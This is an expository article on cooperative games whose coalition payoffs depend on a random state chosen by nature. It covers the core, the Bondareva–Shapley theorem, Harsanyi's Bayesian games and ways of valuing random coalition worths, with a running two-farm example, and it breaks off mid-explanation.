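# Cooperative games with nature as a virtual player: coalitions whose payoffs depend on a random state

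## Coalitions, payoffs and an unknown state

Cooperative game theory studies what groups of players can earn by acting together and how they might divide the earnings so that nobody has reason to leave. Its standard models assume that everyone knows in advance what each group would earn. Cooperative games with nature as a virtual player drop this assumption. In these games, a group's earnings depend on a state that no player controls. The state is a full description of whatever is uncertain, such as the weather, the price of a crop or the skill of a partner. An agreement therefore has to cover several possible states, and whether it holds can depend on how much the players know about the state when they evaluate it.

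### An ordinary cooperative game

In non-cooperative game theory the actors are individual players, and an agreement counts only if keeping it is in each player's self-interest. *Cooperative Games* (Serrano, 2007) describes the actors in cooperative game theory as coalitions. A coalition is any group of players who can act together, including a single player. The grand coalition contains all the players.

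A simple example has two farms in a year that everybody knows will be wet. Farm 1 grows a crop that does well in rain and would earn 6 on its own. Farm 2's crop fails in the wet, so it would earn 0. If they pool their land and labour, they earn 8. The characteristic function, usually written v, gives each coalition's worth. Here v({1}) = 6, v({2}) = 0 and v({1,2}) = 8, and the empty coalition is worth 0 by convention. The function does not describe how a coalition earns its money. Using it also means assuming, as Serrano points out, that outsiders cannot stop a coalition from earning that money, which is reasonable for two farms but much less so for rival firms in one market.

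One number can describe a coalition's prospects only if the members can split that number any way they like, a property called transferable utility. *Properties of the core and other solution concepts of Bel coalitional games* (Grabisch and Lorenzini, 2026) gives the conditions for this, which are that players can pay each other money and that every player's utility increases linearly with money at the same rate. Under these conditions, when farm 1 pays farm 2 one unit of money, farm 1 loses exactly as much utility as farm 2 gains.

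A coalition blocks an agreement when it can secure something that all its members prefer. The core is the set of feasible agreements that no coalition blocks. A list of payoffs is in the core when it adds up to the worth of the grand coalition and gives every coalition S a total of at least v(S). In the wet year farm 1 blocks anything below 6 and farm 2 anything below 0, so farm 1 gets between 6 and 8 and farm 2 gets the rest. The core does not determine how the farms split the 2 they gain by cooperating. Other solution concepts, such as the Shapley value, select a single division. Francis Edgeworth wrote about agreements of this kind in 1881 under the name "final settlements", and Donald Gillies rediscovered them for game theory in the 1950s.

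Some games have an empty core. In Serrano's example, three players divide one unit by majority vote, so any two of them can take all of it. If someone proposes a third each, two players can leave and take half each. The player left with nothing can then offer 0.6 to one of them and keep 0.4. Some pair can improve on any division, including this one.

### Balancedness

An exact test for whether a core is empty uses balanced collections of coalitions. A collection is balanced if each coalition can be given a positive weight so that, for every player, the weights of the coalitions containing that player add up to 1. Serrano interprets the weight as the fraction of time that a coalition operates, so in a balanced collection every player is always busy and never in two coalitions at once. Any partition of the players is balanced, with all weights equal to 1. The three pairs in a three-player game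 are also balanced, with weight 1/2 each. Shapley and Shubik's *On Market Games* (1968) gives a less symmetric example with four players, in which the coalitions {1,2}, {1,3} and {1,4} have weight 1/3 each and {2,3,4} has weight 2/3.

A game is balanced when the players cannot earn more under any timetable than the grand coalition N earns by working full time, which means that the weighted sum of the worths is at most v(N) for every balanced collection. The Bondareva–Shapley theorem states that a game has a nonempty core exactly when it is balanced. Olga Bondareva proved it in 1963, and Shapley (1967) published it in English in *On balanced sets and cores*. The voting game is not balanced, because if each pair works half the time, the three pairs earn 1/2 + 1/2 + 1/2 = 3/2, while the grand coalition earns only 1.

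One half of the proof starts from a division in the core. Each coalition's worth is then at most what its members receive. Multiplying these inequalities by the weights and adding them counts each player's payoff exactly once, because that player's weights sum to 1, so the weighted sum of the worths is at most v(N). The other half uses linear programming to find the smallest total payment that would give every coalition at least its worth. By the duality theorem, this minimum equals the most that any timetable can earn, including the timetable in which the grand coalition works all the time. If the grand coalition earns that much, it can give every coalition at least its worth. In the voting game the minimum is 3/2, a half for each player, so a prize of that size would be just enough to make the core nonempty.

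The test is simple for small games. With two players, the core is nonempty if they earn at least as much together as apart. The farms do, since 8 is more than 6 + 0. A game is superadditive if two separate coalitions never lose by merging. In a superadditive game with three players, the only condition for a nonempty core is that the worths of the three pairs add up to no more than twice v(N).

With infinitely many players, the theorem also requires a lower bound on the worth of coalitions, which finite games do not need. Cornet and Pintér (2026), in *On the Nonemptiness of the Core*, derived this version from a theorem about financial markets. They treat a game as a rule for pricing uncertain payoffs, where players correspond to tomorrow's possible states and coalitions to events. Balancedness then corresponds to the absence of arbitrage, meaning that nobody can make money today from trades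 that cancel out tomorrow.

### Convex games

Convex games, a large class, always pass the test. A game is convex when a player adds at least as much by joining a larger coalition as by joining any smaller coalition inside it. The usual formula is v(S ∪ T) + v(S ∩ T) ≥ v(S) + v(T) for all coalitions S and T. The voting game is not convex, because a voter adds 1 by joining one other voter but nothing by joining a pair, which already has a majority.

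If the players of a convex game join one at a time and each receives the value they add on arrival, the resulting division is in the core. The divisions produced by all the possible orders are the corners of the core. The wet year is convex, since for two players the condition is again just 8 ≥ 6 + 0. Farm 1 gets 6 and farm 2 gets 2 if farm 1 joins first, and they get 8 and 0 if farm 2 joins first. These are the two ends of the range of divisions that no farm blocks. Shapley (1965) described the regular shape that convexity gives the core in *Notes on N-Person Games VII*.

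### One game for each state

Everything so far assumes that each coalition's worth is a fixed number and that everyone knows it. *Bayesian Coalitional Games* (Ieong and Shoham, 2008) identifies these two assumptions and gives an example in which both fail. A carpenter, a painter and a stone mason consider building houses together. Their revenue depends on how skilled each of them is and on which jobs come along, and each knows only their own skill.

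*Cooperative games with uncertainty*, a survey by Grabisch and Lorenzini (2026), separates coalition worths that are merely imprecise, which other authors model as intervals, from worths that depend on an unknown state of the world. The state-based approach specifies one ordinary game for each state. Game theorists often picture the state as chosen by a virtual player, nature, who moves with fixed probabilities and has no stake in the result.

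Suppose the farms do not know whether the year will be wet or dry. Each kind of year has probability 1/2, and both farms accept these odds. A distribution that all players share before they learn anything is called a common prior. Farm 2's crop does as well in a dry year as farm 1's does in a wet one.

| | Wet year | Dry year |
|---|---|---|
| Farm 1 alone earns | 6 | 0 |
| Farm 2 alone earns | 0 | 6 |
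| Both farms together earn | 8 | 8 |
| Core of that year: farm 1 gets | 6 to 8 | 0 to 2 |
| Core of that year: farm 2 gets | the rest, 0 to 2 | the rest, 6 to 8 |

In the dry year, the farms' positions are reversed. Farm 2 can now earn 6 alone and blocks anything less, which leaves at most 2 for farm 1. The weather changes only what each farm could earn alone, not their joint earnings.

In the 1970s, Charnes and Granot did without states and gave each coalition a random worth with its own probability distribution. Habis and Herings (2011), in *Transferable Utility Games with Uncertainty*, object that this leaves out how the worths of different coalitions move together, which can determine whether the core is empty. In the farm example, each farm alone earns 6 with probability 1/2 and 0 otherwise, and together they earn 8 for certain. The same three distributions would fit two farms whose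 crops both do well in wet years. In a wet year, those two farms would earn 6 + 6 = 12 apart and only 8 together, so the core for that year would be empty. In a dry year, each would earn nothing alone, so any division of the 8 without a negative share would be in the core.

Habis and Herings use an example similar to the two farms. There are two equally likely states, and in each of them one player can earn 1 alone, the other can earn 0, and the pair earns 1. Cooperation adds nothing, so the core of each state contains only the division that gives the stronger player everything. The two farms earn an extra 2 by cooperating in either year, so they have something to bargain over.

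Since nobody knows the worths in advance, the players cannot agree on one payoff each. They need a contract that fixes each member's payoff in every state. A contract is feasible if, in each state, the payoffs add up to no more than the coalition earns. For the two farms, one feasible contract gives farm 1 a payoff of 7 if wet and 1 if dry, and farm 2 a payoff of 1 if wet and 7 if dry.

Ieong and Shoham weaken the assumption about money. Payoffs remain transferable within each state, so the farms can still divide a given year's 8 as they please, but not in the game as a whole, because players may value an uncertain payoff differently. One of their players values a contract at its average payoff minus 0.2 times its variance. For a farm with that attitude, working alone gives an even chance of 6 or 0, with an average of 3 and a variance of 9, so it is worth 3 − 1.8 = 1.2. That farm would accept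 any sure payment above 1.2 instead, while a farm that cares only about averages would want at least 3.

### Before, during and after the news

Ieong and Shoham borrow three stages from the non-cooperative theory of games with private information. A player may judge the same contract differently at each stage.

Ex ante means before anyone has learned anything about the weather. Each farm knows the table and the odds, and it considers the contract's payoffs in both years together. Ex post means after everyone knows the weather, when only the payoffs for that year still matter.

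The interim stage lies between these two, when each player knows only their private information. If neither farm has a forecast, this stage is the same as the ex ante one. Suppose instead that farm 1 buys a seasonal forecast that is never wrong, and farm 2 does not see it. In spring farm 1 knows whether the year will be wet or dry, while farm 2 still gives each probability 1/2. An information partition represents this formally by grouping together the states that a given player cannot tell apart. Farm 1's partition puts wet and dry in separate groups, and farm 2's puts them in one.

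The stages describe what players know, not whether nature has chosen the state. In *Cooperative Games with Incomplete Information*, Forges and Serrano (2011) assume that nature chooses before the ex ante stage, when no player has yet learned anything about the choice. They also warn that the characteristic function becomes questionable at the interim stage. What the two farms can achieve together in spring may depend on whether farm 1 shares its forecast, and the function does not account for that.

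The term "ex post core" has two meanings. Ieong and Shoham use it for the set of contracts that no coalition would block in any state, so for the farms it contains only contracts that no coalition would block in either column of the table. Grabisch and Lorenzini find this unnatural and would keep the name for the core of the one game that the true state selects, which in a wet year is the game in the wet column.

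Under the simplest contract the farms could sign, they pool the 8 and take 4 each, whatever the weather. Is that contract stable, and does the answer change between the signing, the time farm 1 reads its forecast, and the time both farms know whether it rained?

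## How nature enters the game as a player

Farm 1's forecast makes the even split harder to judge than it looks from the table of payoffs. Once farm 1 has read the forecast, farm 2 has to guess what farm 1 now expects, and farm 1 has to guess what farm 2 will guess. If farm 2 isn't sure that farm 1 bought a forecast, both farms have more to guess. Game theory had no workable model of such situations until John Harsanyi published a three-part paper in 1967 and 1968. He represented everything the players do not know about each other as the result of a single random draw by nature at the start of the game.

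### From an unknown game to an unknown type

Harsanyi (1967), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*, distinguished incomplete from imperfect information. Players have incomplete information when some of them do not fully know the rules, which include every player's payoffs and available moves. They have imperfect information when they know the rules but have not seen all the earlier moves, including moves of chance. Poker players have complete but imperfect information because they know the rules and the odds of every deal but have not seen each other's cards.

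Incomplete information leads to a regress. Suppose that neither of two players knows the other's payoffs. Player 1's choice depends on what player 1 expects player 2's payoffs to be, which Harsanyi calls a first-order expectation. It also depends on what player 1 thinks player 2 expects player 1's payoffs to be, which is a second-order expectation, and so on without end. If players express their expectations as probabilities, a second-order expectation is a probability distribution over probability distributions. In a game with ten players, each player needs nine first-order expectations and eighty-one second-order ones. Harsanyi believed that this regress was the main reason why the theory of such games had made so little progress.

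The solution starts by turning every kind of ignorance into ignorance about payoffs. Players may not know what their actions will lead to, what the others want, or what the others are able to do. Ignorance about what others can do can be treated as ignorance about payoffs because a move that a player cannot make has the same effect on the game as a move with a payoff so low that the player would never make it. In Harsanyi's example, an army does not know how many guns the enemy has. The army can treat "fire half the guns" as an enemy move with an unknown effect, or "fire 500 guns" as an enemy move that may not be available.

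Harsanyi next sorts the unknown quantities by who knows them. Some, such as the weather before any forecast, are unknown to everybody. Each player averages over these with their own probabilities to get an expected payoff. Others, such as a firm's costs, are known to one player and hidden from the rest. For each player, Harsanyi puts these private quantities into one list, together with whatever determines that player's beliefs about the others. Each possible version of the list is a type, so a type covers everything a player privately knows. Players know their own type but are unsure of the others' types. Since a type covers beliefs as well as payoffs, uncertainty about what player 2 thinks about player 1 is part of the uncertainty about player 2's type.

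Suppose that nature draws a combination of types from a probability distribution that everybody knows, then shows each player only their own type. The players now all know the rules but have not seen part of a chance move, as in poker, so the new game has complete but imperfect information. Harsanyi calls it a Bayesian game.

The new game can replace the original only if every player holds the same beliefs in both. Player i has type c_i, and the other players have types c^i. In the original situation, player i holds a belief R_i(c^i | c_i) about the others' types. In the new game, player i learns c_i and computes the conditional probability R\*(c^i | c_i) from the lottery's distribution R\*. Harsanyi calls the two games Bayes-equivalent when these probabilities agree for every player and every type, and the payoffs and available moves are also the same. He then assumes that people play Bayes-equivalent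 games in the same way. The justification is that a player who maximises expected payoff acts on a personal probability of 0.3 exactly as on a known frequency of 0.3.

Harsanyi illustrates the construction with two firms that compete on price without knowing each other's costs. Nature makes four random draws. Two determine the firms' costs and finances, and two determine how much each firm learns about its rival. Each firm knows its own costs and how well informed it is, but not how well informed its rival is.

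### States and information partitions

The same construction works for the farms. Suppose farm 2 believes there is a probability of 1/2 that farm 1 has bought a forecast, whatever the weather, and farm 1 knows this. The lottery then has four equally likely outcomes.

| State | Weather | Does farm 1 have a forecast? | Probability | Farm 1's type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Wet | Yes | 1/4 | Knows it will be wet |
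| B | Dry | Yes | 1/4 | Knows it will be dry |
| C | Wet | No | 1/4 | No forecast |
| D | Dry | No | 1/4 | No forecast |

Farm 1 has three types and farm 2 has one. Working alone, farm 1 expects 6 if it knows the year will be wet, 0 if it knows the year will be dry, and 3 if it has no forecast.

Battigalli (2023), in *General Bayesian Games and Equilibrium*, starts from the states and derives the types. Each player receives a signal in each state, and a type is the set of states in which the player receives the same signal. These sets form the player's information partition, which consists of {A}, {B} and {C, D} for farm 1 and the single set {A, B, C, D} for farm 2. A type's beliefs are conditional probabilities. The probability it gives to an event is the total probability of the states in its set where the event happens, divided by the probability of the whole set. For farm 1 without a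 forecast, the probability of a wet year is 1/4 divided by 1/2, which is 1/2. Every type must have a positive probability, because the rule divides by it.

A player knows an event if it happens in every state of the player's group. In state A, farm 1 knows that the year will be wet. Farm 2 never knows the weather, and it never knows whether farm 1 does. Farm 1 always knows that farm 2 lacks this information, because farm 2's group is the same in every state. The table therefore shows what one farm thinks the other thinks, at any order, without a separate list of expectations.

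Two states were enough when farm 2 was sure that farm 1 had a forecast. Once farm 2 is unsure, each state has to specify who knows what as well as the weather. One can construct the states from types by listing every combination of types together with whatever nobody knows. Two states belong to the same group for a player if the player has the same type in both. Zamir's encyclopedia article *Bayesian games* covers both Harsanyi's model and the model with states that Robert Aumann developed.

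Battigalli points out that the same mathematics can represent two different situations. In one, chance has made a move, such as the weather, and the players have learned different things about it. In the other, no draw ever took place and the players are simply ignorant about each other, as with the skill of Ieong and Shoham's carpenter. The difference matters for contracts. The farms can meet in winter, before anyone has a forecast, and sign an agreement ex ante. The carpenter could never have signed a contract without knowing anything about their own skill, so for the carpenter the ex ante stage is only a device of the model.

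### When the lottery takes place

Harsanyi describes three versions of the lottery, which differ in what nature draws and when.

In the random-vector model, the players stay the same, and nature draws their types after the game has begun. The farms' table uses this model. Oddly, the model implies that every player exists for a moment without knowing their own costs or tastes.

In the prior-lottery model, nature chooses the players by drawing one candidate for each role from that role's population, which includes every type. In the price example, nature draws each firm from a population of possible firms with different costs and ways of getting information. Harsanyi thinks this model best represents the social process that brings real players together, as seen by an outsider who has all the information the players share but none of their private information. Formally, though, it is not a game,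 because a game's players must be specified before any move, including a chance move.

Reinhard Selten suggested the posterior-lottery model to Harsanyi. It treats every type as a separate player. All the players choose what they would do, and then a lottery selects one for each role to be active. The others receive nothing. The farms' game would have four players, three versions of farm 1 and one farm 2, and two of them would be active. Harsanyi calls the other two fictitious. The version of farm 1 that knows the year will be wet is active only a quarter of the time, so its expected payoff is a quarter of what it would be if it were always active. Dividing its payoff by its chance of selection in advance corrects for this.

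Harsanyi regards the three versions as essentially equivalent, since the payoffs, information and probabilities are the same in all three. A player whose plan maximises the average payoff over all types also maximises the payoff of each type, except perhaps types with probability zero. So a player acting alone loses nothing by planning before learning their type. Bargaining is different, because a farm with a forecast may refuse terms it would have accepted in winter. Harsanyi therefore distinguishes games with immediate commitment from games with delayed commitment.

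Harsanyi also warns that constructing the Bayesian game does not solve it, because someone still has to define what counts as a reasonable outcome. He proposes an equilibrium in which every type makes its best reply. For cooperative games, the corresponding task is to define what a coalition is worth and which contracts it would block.

### Consistent and inconsistent beliefs

The construction works only if a single lottery could have produced all the players' beliefs. Harsanyi calls such beliefs consistent, and the lottery's probability distribution is the common prior.

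Suppose each farm privately tests its soil, and the result is either good or poor. Farm 1 believes, whatever its own result, that farm 2's result is the same with probability 0.8. If farm 2 believes the same about farm 1, the beliefs are consistent, and we can work out the lottery from them. Each farm thinks a match is four times as likely as a mismatch, whether its own soil is good or poor, so the only distribution that fits gives 0.4 to both good, 0.4 to both poor, and 0.1 to each of the two mixed cases. Now suppose farm 2 instead gives a match a probability of only 0.2, whatever its own result. No lottery fits these beliefs, because the probability of a match would have to equal both farm 1's 0.8 and farm 2's 0.2.

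Harsanyi (1968), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by `Bayesian' Players, Part III*, showed that when a common prior exists, it is unique unless the game splits into separate parts and the players always know which part they are in. For example, if both farms are certain that their results match, any lottery between "both good" and "both poor" fits their beliefs. The lottery's odds don't matter to farms that have already seen their results, but they would matter for a contract signed before the tests.

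Harsanyi recommends a consistent model unless there is a special reason to use another. His reasoning is that people with the same information should have the same beliefs, so different beliefs point to different information. Some inconsistencies also disappear when the model describes more fully what each player privately knows. Critics reply that when no draw took place, the players never shared an earlier distribution, so it is hard to say what the assumption commits anyone to. Subjective probability theory infers a person's probabilities from that person's own choices, and it gives no reason why two people's probabilities should agree. *Joint Coherence in Games of Incomplete Information*, an article in *Management Science*, calls the relation between that theory and solutions like Harsanyi's controversial, and compares the common prior to a joint random draw from populations with known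 proportions of types. This comparison is easier to accept for the weather, which has long records, than for the skill of a new partner.

Selten's version also works when the players' beliefs are inconsistent (they have no common prior), because every type is a separate player and can have its own probabilities.

A common prior also gives each coalition in a cooperative game a single average worth. Without one, part of what the members expect to gain can come from betting against each other. Suppose two farms share a harvest that is always 8, and farm 1 gives a wet year probability 0.8 while farm 2 gives it 0.2. If they agree that farm 1 takes the whole harvest in a wet year and farm 2 takes it in a dry year, each expects 0.8 × 8 = 6.4. Together they expect 12.8, and the extra 4.8 comes entirely from their disagreement about the probability.

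### Nature as chance and nature as an opponent

In Harsanyi's construction, nature is a chance player with no stake in the result. It does not join coalitions, and the farms cannot change the odds with offers or threats.

A more pessimistic reading makes nature an opponent. It follows John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's original definition of a coalition's worth, which Nakayama describes in *The Dawn of Modern Theory of Games*. The coalition plays a two-person game against everybody outside it, in which one side's gain is the other's loss, and its worth is the amount it can guarantee itself even if the outsiders do their best to hurt it.

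If nature takes the place of the outsiders, a coalition is worth what it earns in its worst state. Farm 1 earns 0 in a dry year and farm 2 earns 0 in a wet year, so each is worth 0 alone, while together they are still worth 8. If nature is instead a chance player, each farm alone is worth 3 on average. The worst-case reading needs no probabilities, so it can be used without a common prior. But it requires nature to choose a dry year against farm 1 and a wet year against farm 2, which cannot both happen in the same year.

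The assumption of hostility is questionable even when the opponents are people. In an example by J. C. C. McKinsey, only one of the two players, player 2, has a choice. One option gives player 1 nothing and player 2 a loss of 1000. The other gives player 1 a payoff of 10 and player 2 nothing. Player 1 alone is worth 0, because player 2 can choose the first option. Player 2 alone is also worth 0, and together they are worth 10. The characteristic function therefore puts the two players in equal positions, even though player 2 would lose 1000 by carrying out the threat. Nature has no payoff, so the worst state would neither hurt nor benefit it. Assuming the worst state is therefore a cautious standard for a coalition that does not trust its odds, and it does not predict which state will occur.

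### The fictitious player

Von Neumann and Morgenstern also added a fictitious player, in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944). Their theory first dealt with zero-sum games, in which the payoffs always add up to zero, and the extra player let them extend it to other games. If n people play the original game, the fictitious player is number n + 1 and receives minus the sum of the others' payoffs. The enlarged game is therefore zero-sum, so the existing theory applies to it. ProofWiki's *Non-Zero-Sum Game as Zero-Sum Game* gives a different rule, under which the extra player settles the whole total with one chosen player. That rule changes the chosen player's payoff, whereas von Neumann and Morgenstern's leaves all the original players' payoffs unchanged.

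The fictitious player makes no moves and takes no part in the bargaining. A small game shows why this exclusion is necessary. Two people each secretly pick the number 1 or 2. If both pick 1, each gains 1/2, and otherwise each loses 1. The fictitious player therefore loses 1 when the two cooperate and gains 2 when they do not. In the enlarged game every player alone is worth −1 and every pair is worth 1, so these values don't distinguish the fictitious player from the two people. If the fictitious player could bargain, it would pay person 2 to pick 2. Each person would then lose 1 and the fictitious player would gain 2, leaving it and person 2 with 1 to share. With the fictitious player excluded, the two people pick 1 and share the gain of 1, and neither accepts less than −1.

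The fictitious player is a precedent for adding a player who does not exist, but unlike nature as a chance player, it receives a payoff and makes no moves. Von Neumann and Morgenstern also excluded the fictitious player from every coalition that the real players could form.

### What happens if nature receives a share

If nature were literally a player, it could join coalitions and would receive part of the proceeds. In a made-up example to test this reading, a project needs two people and earns 10 in a good state and 4 in a bad one. Nature is the third player, and its joining a coalition means that the state is good. The coalition of the two people without nature is worth 4, the coalition of all three players is worth 10, and every other coalition is worth 0.

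The Shapley value gives each player the average amount they add on joining, over all orders of arrival. Nature adds 6 if it arrives after both people and nothing otherwise. It arrives last in two of the six orders, so its share is 6 × 2/6 = 2. By symmetry, the two people receive 4 each, or 8 in total.

The promised 8 does not match the project's earnings in either state. In the good state the project earns 10, and nobody collects nature's 2. In the bad state it earns 4, which is 4 less than the people were promised. If the two states are equally likely, it earns 7 on average, still less than 8. The calculation does not use the probability of the good state, so the promise would be 8 however likely that state was.

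The calculation does contain a hidden probability, however. If the good state has probability p, the project earns 4 + 6p on average, which equals 8 when p is 2/3. Treating nature as a member therefore has the same effect as assuming that the good state has probability 2/3. If a project needs n people, nature arrives last with probability 1/(n + 1), and the people are promised the average that they would earn if the good state had probability n/(n + 1). The implied probability is 1/2 for a project that needs one person and 9/10 for one that needs nine, although needing more people does not make the good state more likely.

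The answer also depends on which state is labelled as nature joining, even though the project and its two states stay the same. If nature's joining means that the state is bad, the two people are worth 10 without nature and 4 with it. Nature now adds −6 when it arrives last, so its share is −2, and the people are promised 6 in total instead of 8.

In an online discussion of the Shapley value, a commenter objected that it gives a surgeon and a nurse equal credit for an operation although surgeons are scarcer. Another commenter proposed adding virtual players in proportion to availability. If a successful operation is worth 10, adding a second nurse raises the surgeon's share from 5 to 6.67 and gives each nurse 1.67.

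If nature is instead a chance player, the coalition's worth depends on the probability of each state, as it should. At even odds, the two people are worth 7 on average, or 3.5 each if they share equally, and nature receives no payoff.

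## What a coalition is worth when the state is random

When nature is a chance player, the worth of a coalition S is a random variable that equals v_ω(S) in state ω. Farm 1 alone earns 6 or 0, depending on the weather. To judge a contract, farm 1 has to compare what the contract pays with what it could earn alone, which is easier if a single number summarizes "6 or 0". Theorists have proposed several such numbers since the 1970s, ranging from 0 to 6 for farm 1 alone.

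### The expected worth

The most common choice is the average over states, V(S) = Σ π(ω) v_ω(S), where π(ω) is the probability of state ω. These averages form an ordinary game, called the expected game. For the farms, its worths are 3, 3 and 8.

Valuing a coalition by its average payoff suits risk-neutral players. *Cooperative games with stochastic payoffs* (Suijs, Borm and colleagues, 1995) defines such a player as one who is always indifferent between a random payoff and receiving its average for certain. A risk-averse player never prefers the random payoff and sometimes strictly prefers the sure average. A risk-loving player has the opposite preferences.

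If all members are risk-neutral, V(S) determines which expected payoffs the coalition can give them. The earlier project needs two people and earns 10 or 4 with equal probability, so V = 7. One person can receive a fixed 5 and the other whatever remains, which is 5 in the good state and −1 in the bad one, or 2 on average. Changing the fixed payment gives any other division of the 7. No contract can give the two a higher total expected payoff, because their payoffs in each state add up to at most what the project earns there.

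The average leaves out the spread in earnings, so a farm that earns 3 every year has the same expected worth as farm 1. It also leaves out when each farm does well, so two farms whose crops both thrive in wet years have the same expected game.

### Promising a fractile

Abraham Charnes and Daniel Granot had a different purpose in the 1970s. Their players want to know, before the earnings are in, how much they can promise each other with a good chance of keeping the promise. Let F_N(t) be the probability that the grand coalition earns at most t. As Grabisch and Lorenzini set out the model, the players pick a level α between 0 and 1 and promise themselves a total of

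x(N) = min{t : F_N(t) ≥ α}.

This number is an α-quantile of the distribution of the coalition's earnings, and at α = 1/2 it is a median. The coalition earns less than this with probability at most α, so promising this amount is cautious when α is low.

Once the players know the earnings, they correct the promised payoffs. Granot (1977), in *Cooperative Games in Stochastic Characteristic Function Form*, extended the theory to players who split into several groups, each with its own level, and suggested a correction that keeps the ratios between the promised payoffs. Suppose the two people in the project agree to split 3 to 1. At level 0.4 the fractile is 4, so they promise 3 and 1. If the project then earns 10, they receive 7.5 and 2.5. At level 0.6 the fractile is 10, so they promise 7.5 and 2.5. If the project then earns only 4, they receive 3 and 1. As long as the ratio is fixed, the level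 affects the promised payoffs but not the final ones.

The level is part of the promise and does not describe any player's taste for risk. Suijs and colleagues read the model as assuming that all players are risk-neutral. Charnes and Granot also do not replace every coalition's worth with a fractile. For a coalition that has not formed, they use the probability that it would earn more than its members have been promised. Their prior nucleolus, a rule for choosing among promises, uses that probability.

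A farm that stays on its own is a group of one, so it has a fractile too. At level 1/2 the formula gives 0.

### Quantile preferences

Suijs and colleagues, whose paper appeared in a journal in 1999, put the level into the players' preferences. Player i has a personal level α_i and ranks random payoffs by the quantile

u(X) = sup{t : F_X(t) ≤ α_i},

where F_X(t) is the probability that X is at most t. For farm 1 at level 1/2 this gives 6, whereas Charnes and Granot's formula gives 0.

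Both numbers are medians of farm 1's earnings. Their distribution function is 0 for negative amounts, 1/2 from 0 up to just below 6, and 1 from 6 onwards. Charnes and Granot's formula gives 0, the left end of the stretch where the function equals 1/2. This is the smallest amount that the earnings stay at or below with probability at least 1/2. The formula of Suijs and colleagues gives 6, the right end, which is the largest amount that the earnings equal or exceed with probability at least 1/2.

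The choice of formula matters only when the distribution function is flat at exactly the chosen level. For the farm, both formulas give 0 at level 0.49 and 6 at level 0.51. In an example by Suijs and colleagues, the price of a good is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 6, and both formulas give 6α, which is 3 at level 1/2. Papers use different formulas. Suijs and Borm (1996), in *Cooperative games with stochastic payoffs*, write the condition as F_X(t) < α, which gives the farm 0 at level 1/2. Timmer, Borm and Tijs, in *Convexity in Stochastic Cooperative Situations*, use the formula that gives 6.

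A median can also jump when the odds barely change. If the probability of a wet year rises from 0.49 to 0.51, the farm's median goes from 0 to 6 under either definition, while its expected worth goes from 2.94 to 3.06.

A quantile level is not a fixed attitude to risk in the sense defined above. A player with level 0.4 values farm 1's harvest at 0, well below its average of 3, which looks like risk aversion. But if a payoff is 5 with probability 0.7 and 0 otherwise, the same player values it at 5, well above its average of 3.5. Suijs and colleagues therefore use the levels only to compare players, and treat the one with the lower level as more averse to risk. Rostek (2010) points out in *Quantile Maximization in Decision Theory* that choosing by the lowest quantile means choosing by the worst outcome, and choosing by the highest means choosing by the best.

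In this model a coalition also chooses an action, such as what to plant, and each action a leads to random earnings X_S(a). Member i receives d_i + r_i(X_S(a) − E[X_S(a)]). The fixed sums d_i add up to the average earnings. The shares r_i, which cannot be negative, add up to 1 and divide the deviation from the average. The coalition's worth is then the highest quantile that any member assigns to any available action:

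w(S) = max over a in A_S, max over i in S, of u_i(X_S(a)).

The maximum over members appears because the coalition does best by giving all the risk to the member who minds it least. Suppose person A has level 0.3 and values the project at 4, while person B has level 0.6 and values it at 10. If A takes a sure 5, B is left with 5 or −1 at equal odds and values that at 5. Their valuations add up to 10, although the project earns 10 only half the time and B loses 1 the other half.

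Without the rule about shares, the worth would be infinite. Suppose the two farms, which both have level 1/2 and use the higher median, could sign any contract that pays out a total of 8 each year. Farm 1 could receive 100 in a wet year and pay 92 in a dry one, and farm 2 could do the reverse. Each farm would value this contract at 100, and the farms could raise the stakes without limit.

### Deterministic equivalents

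Quantiles are one case of a more general method. Suijs and Borm ask how much money, paid for certain, a player would consider exactly as good as a random payoff X. They call this amount m_i(X) the deterministic equivalent. It must rank payoffs as the player does, and adding a sure amount d to X must raise it by exactly d. The worth of a coalition is then the largest total of its members' equivalents:

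x_S = max { E[X_S(a)] + Σ m_i( r_i (X_S(a) − E[X_S(a)]) ) },

where the maximum runs over the actions and the shares. The fixed sums drop out, since moving a sure unit from one member to another leaves the total unchanged.

With this formula, a coalition can create value just by spreading risk. Suppose two people each value a payoff at its average minus 0.2 times its variance, like Ieong and Shoham's player. If one of them bears all the project's risk, the variance is 9, so the project is worth 7 − 1.8 = 5.2. If they split the risk equally, each bears a variance of 2.25, so the project is worth 7 − 0.9 = 6.1. A lone farm is still worth 1.2 under this rule.

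Suijs and colleagues point out that, under the variance rule, a sufficiently risk-averse player can reject a payoff that is plainly better. For example, suppose a farm earns 20 or 0 with equal probability. Its average is 10 and its variance is 100, so the rule values it at −10, and the player would rather have nothing than a harvest that can never be negative.

Yang (2023), in *A Partial Order for Strictly Positive Coalitional Games*, uses the standard deviation, the square root of the variance, and gives all players the same aversion to it. Half of farm 1's harvest is then worth half as much as all of it, so each coalition's worth is the value of its total earnings. Suppose each farm's harvest has an average of 3 and a standard deviation of 3, the harvests are independent, and pooling has no other benefit. If players value a harvest at its average minus half its standard deviation, one farm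 is worth 1.5 and two farms are worth 6 − 0.5 × 3√2, or about 3.9, which is more than twice as much. Players who ignored risk would value two farms at twice one farm. More aversion to risk raises the worth of large coalitions relative to small ones, and Yang proves that this makes stable groupings larger. The proof also covers players who look at the average over the worst part of the distribution. For farm 1, that average is 0 over the worst half and 2 over the worst three quarters.

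Players cannot always compensate each other with sure payments. Timmer and colleagues give the example of creditors who divide a bankrupt firm's portfolio of shares and options. In their model, each member of a coalition receives a multiple of the coalition's random earnings, and a player compares two coalitions by finding the fraction of one payoff that is as good as the other. A risk-neutral farm 1 would want at least 3/8 of the joint harvest, and a farm that judges payoffs by the higher median would want 6/8. The model requires the quantiles of all nonzero earnings to be positive, so it excludes a farm with a level below 1/2, because that farm's quantile is 0.

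### A set of utility vectors

A deterministic equivalent does not give a fixed measure of worth when a player's attitude to risk depends on how much money the player has. Suppose a farm's utility is the square root of its payoff, averaged over the two years. Its harvest of 6 or 0 gives a utility of √6/2, or about 1.22, the same as a sure payment of 1.5. If the farm also receives a sure 10, the harvest is worth the same as an additional sure payment of about 2.8. The harvest therefore has no single sure equivalent, and a coalition's total depends on how its members divide the sure money.

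Habis and Herings describe the alternative, which is to keep the whole set of utilities that the members can reach together. For a coalition C this is

When the state is random, the worth of a coalition C is the set V(C) of utility vectors (u_i(x_i)), with one entry for each member i, that C can achieve by dividing its payoff in each state. Each member's payoff x_i can depend on the state, and in every state s the members' payoffs must add up to at most v_s(C), the amount C is worth in that state.

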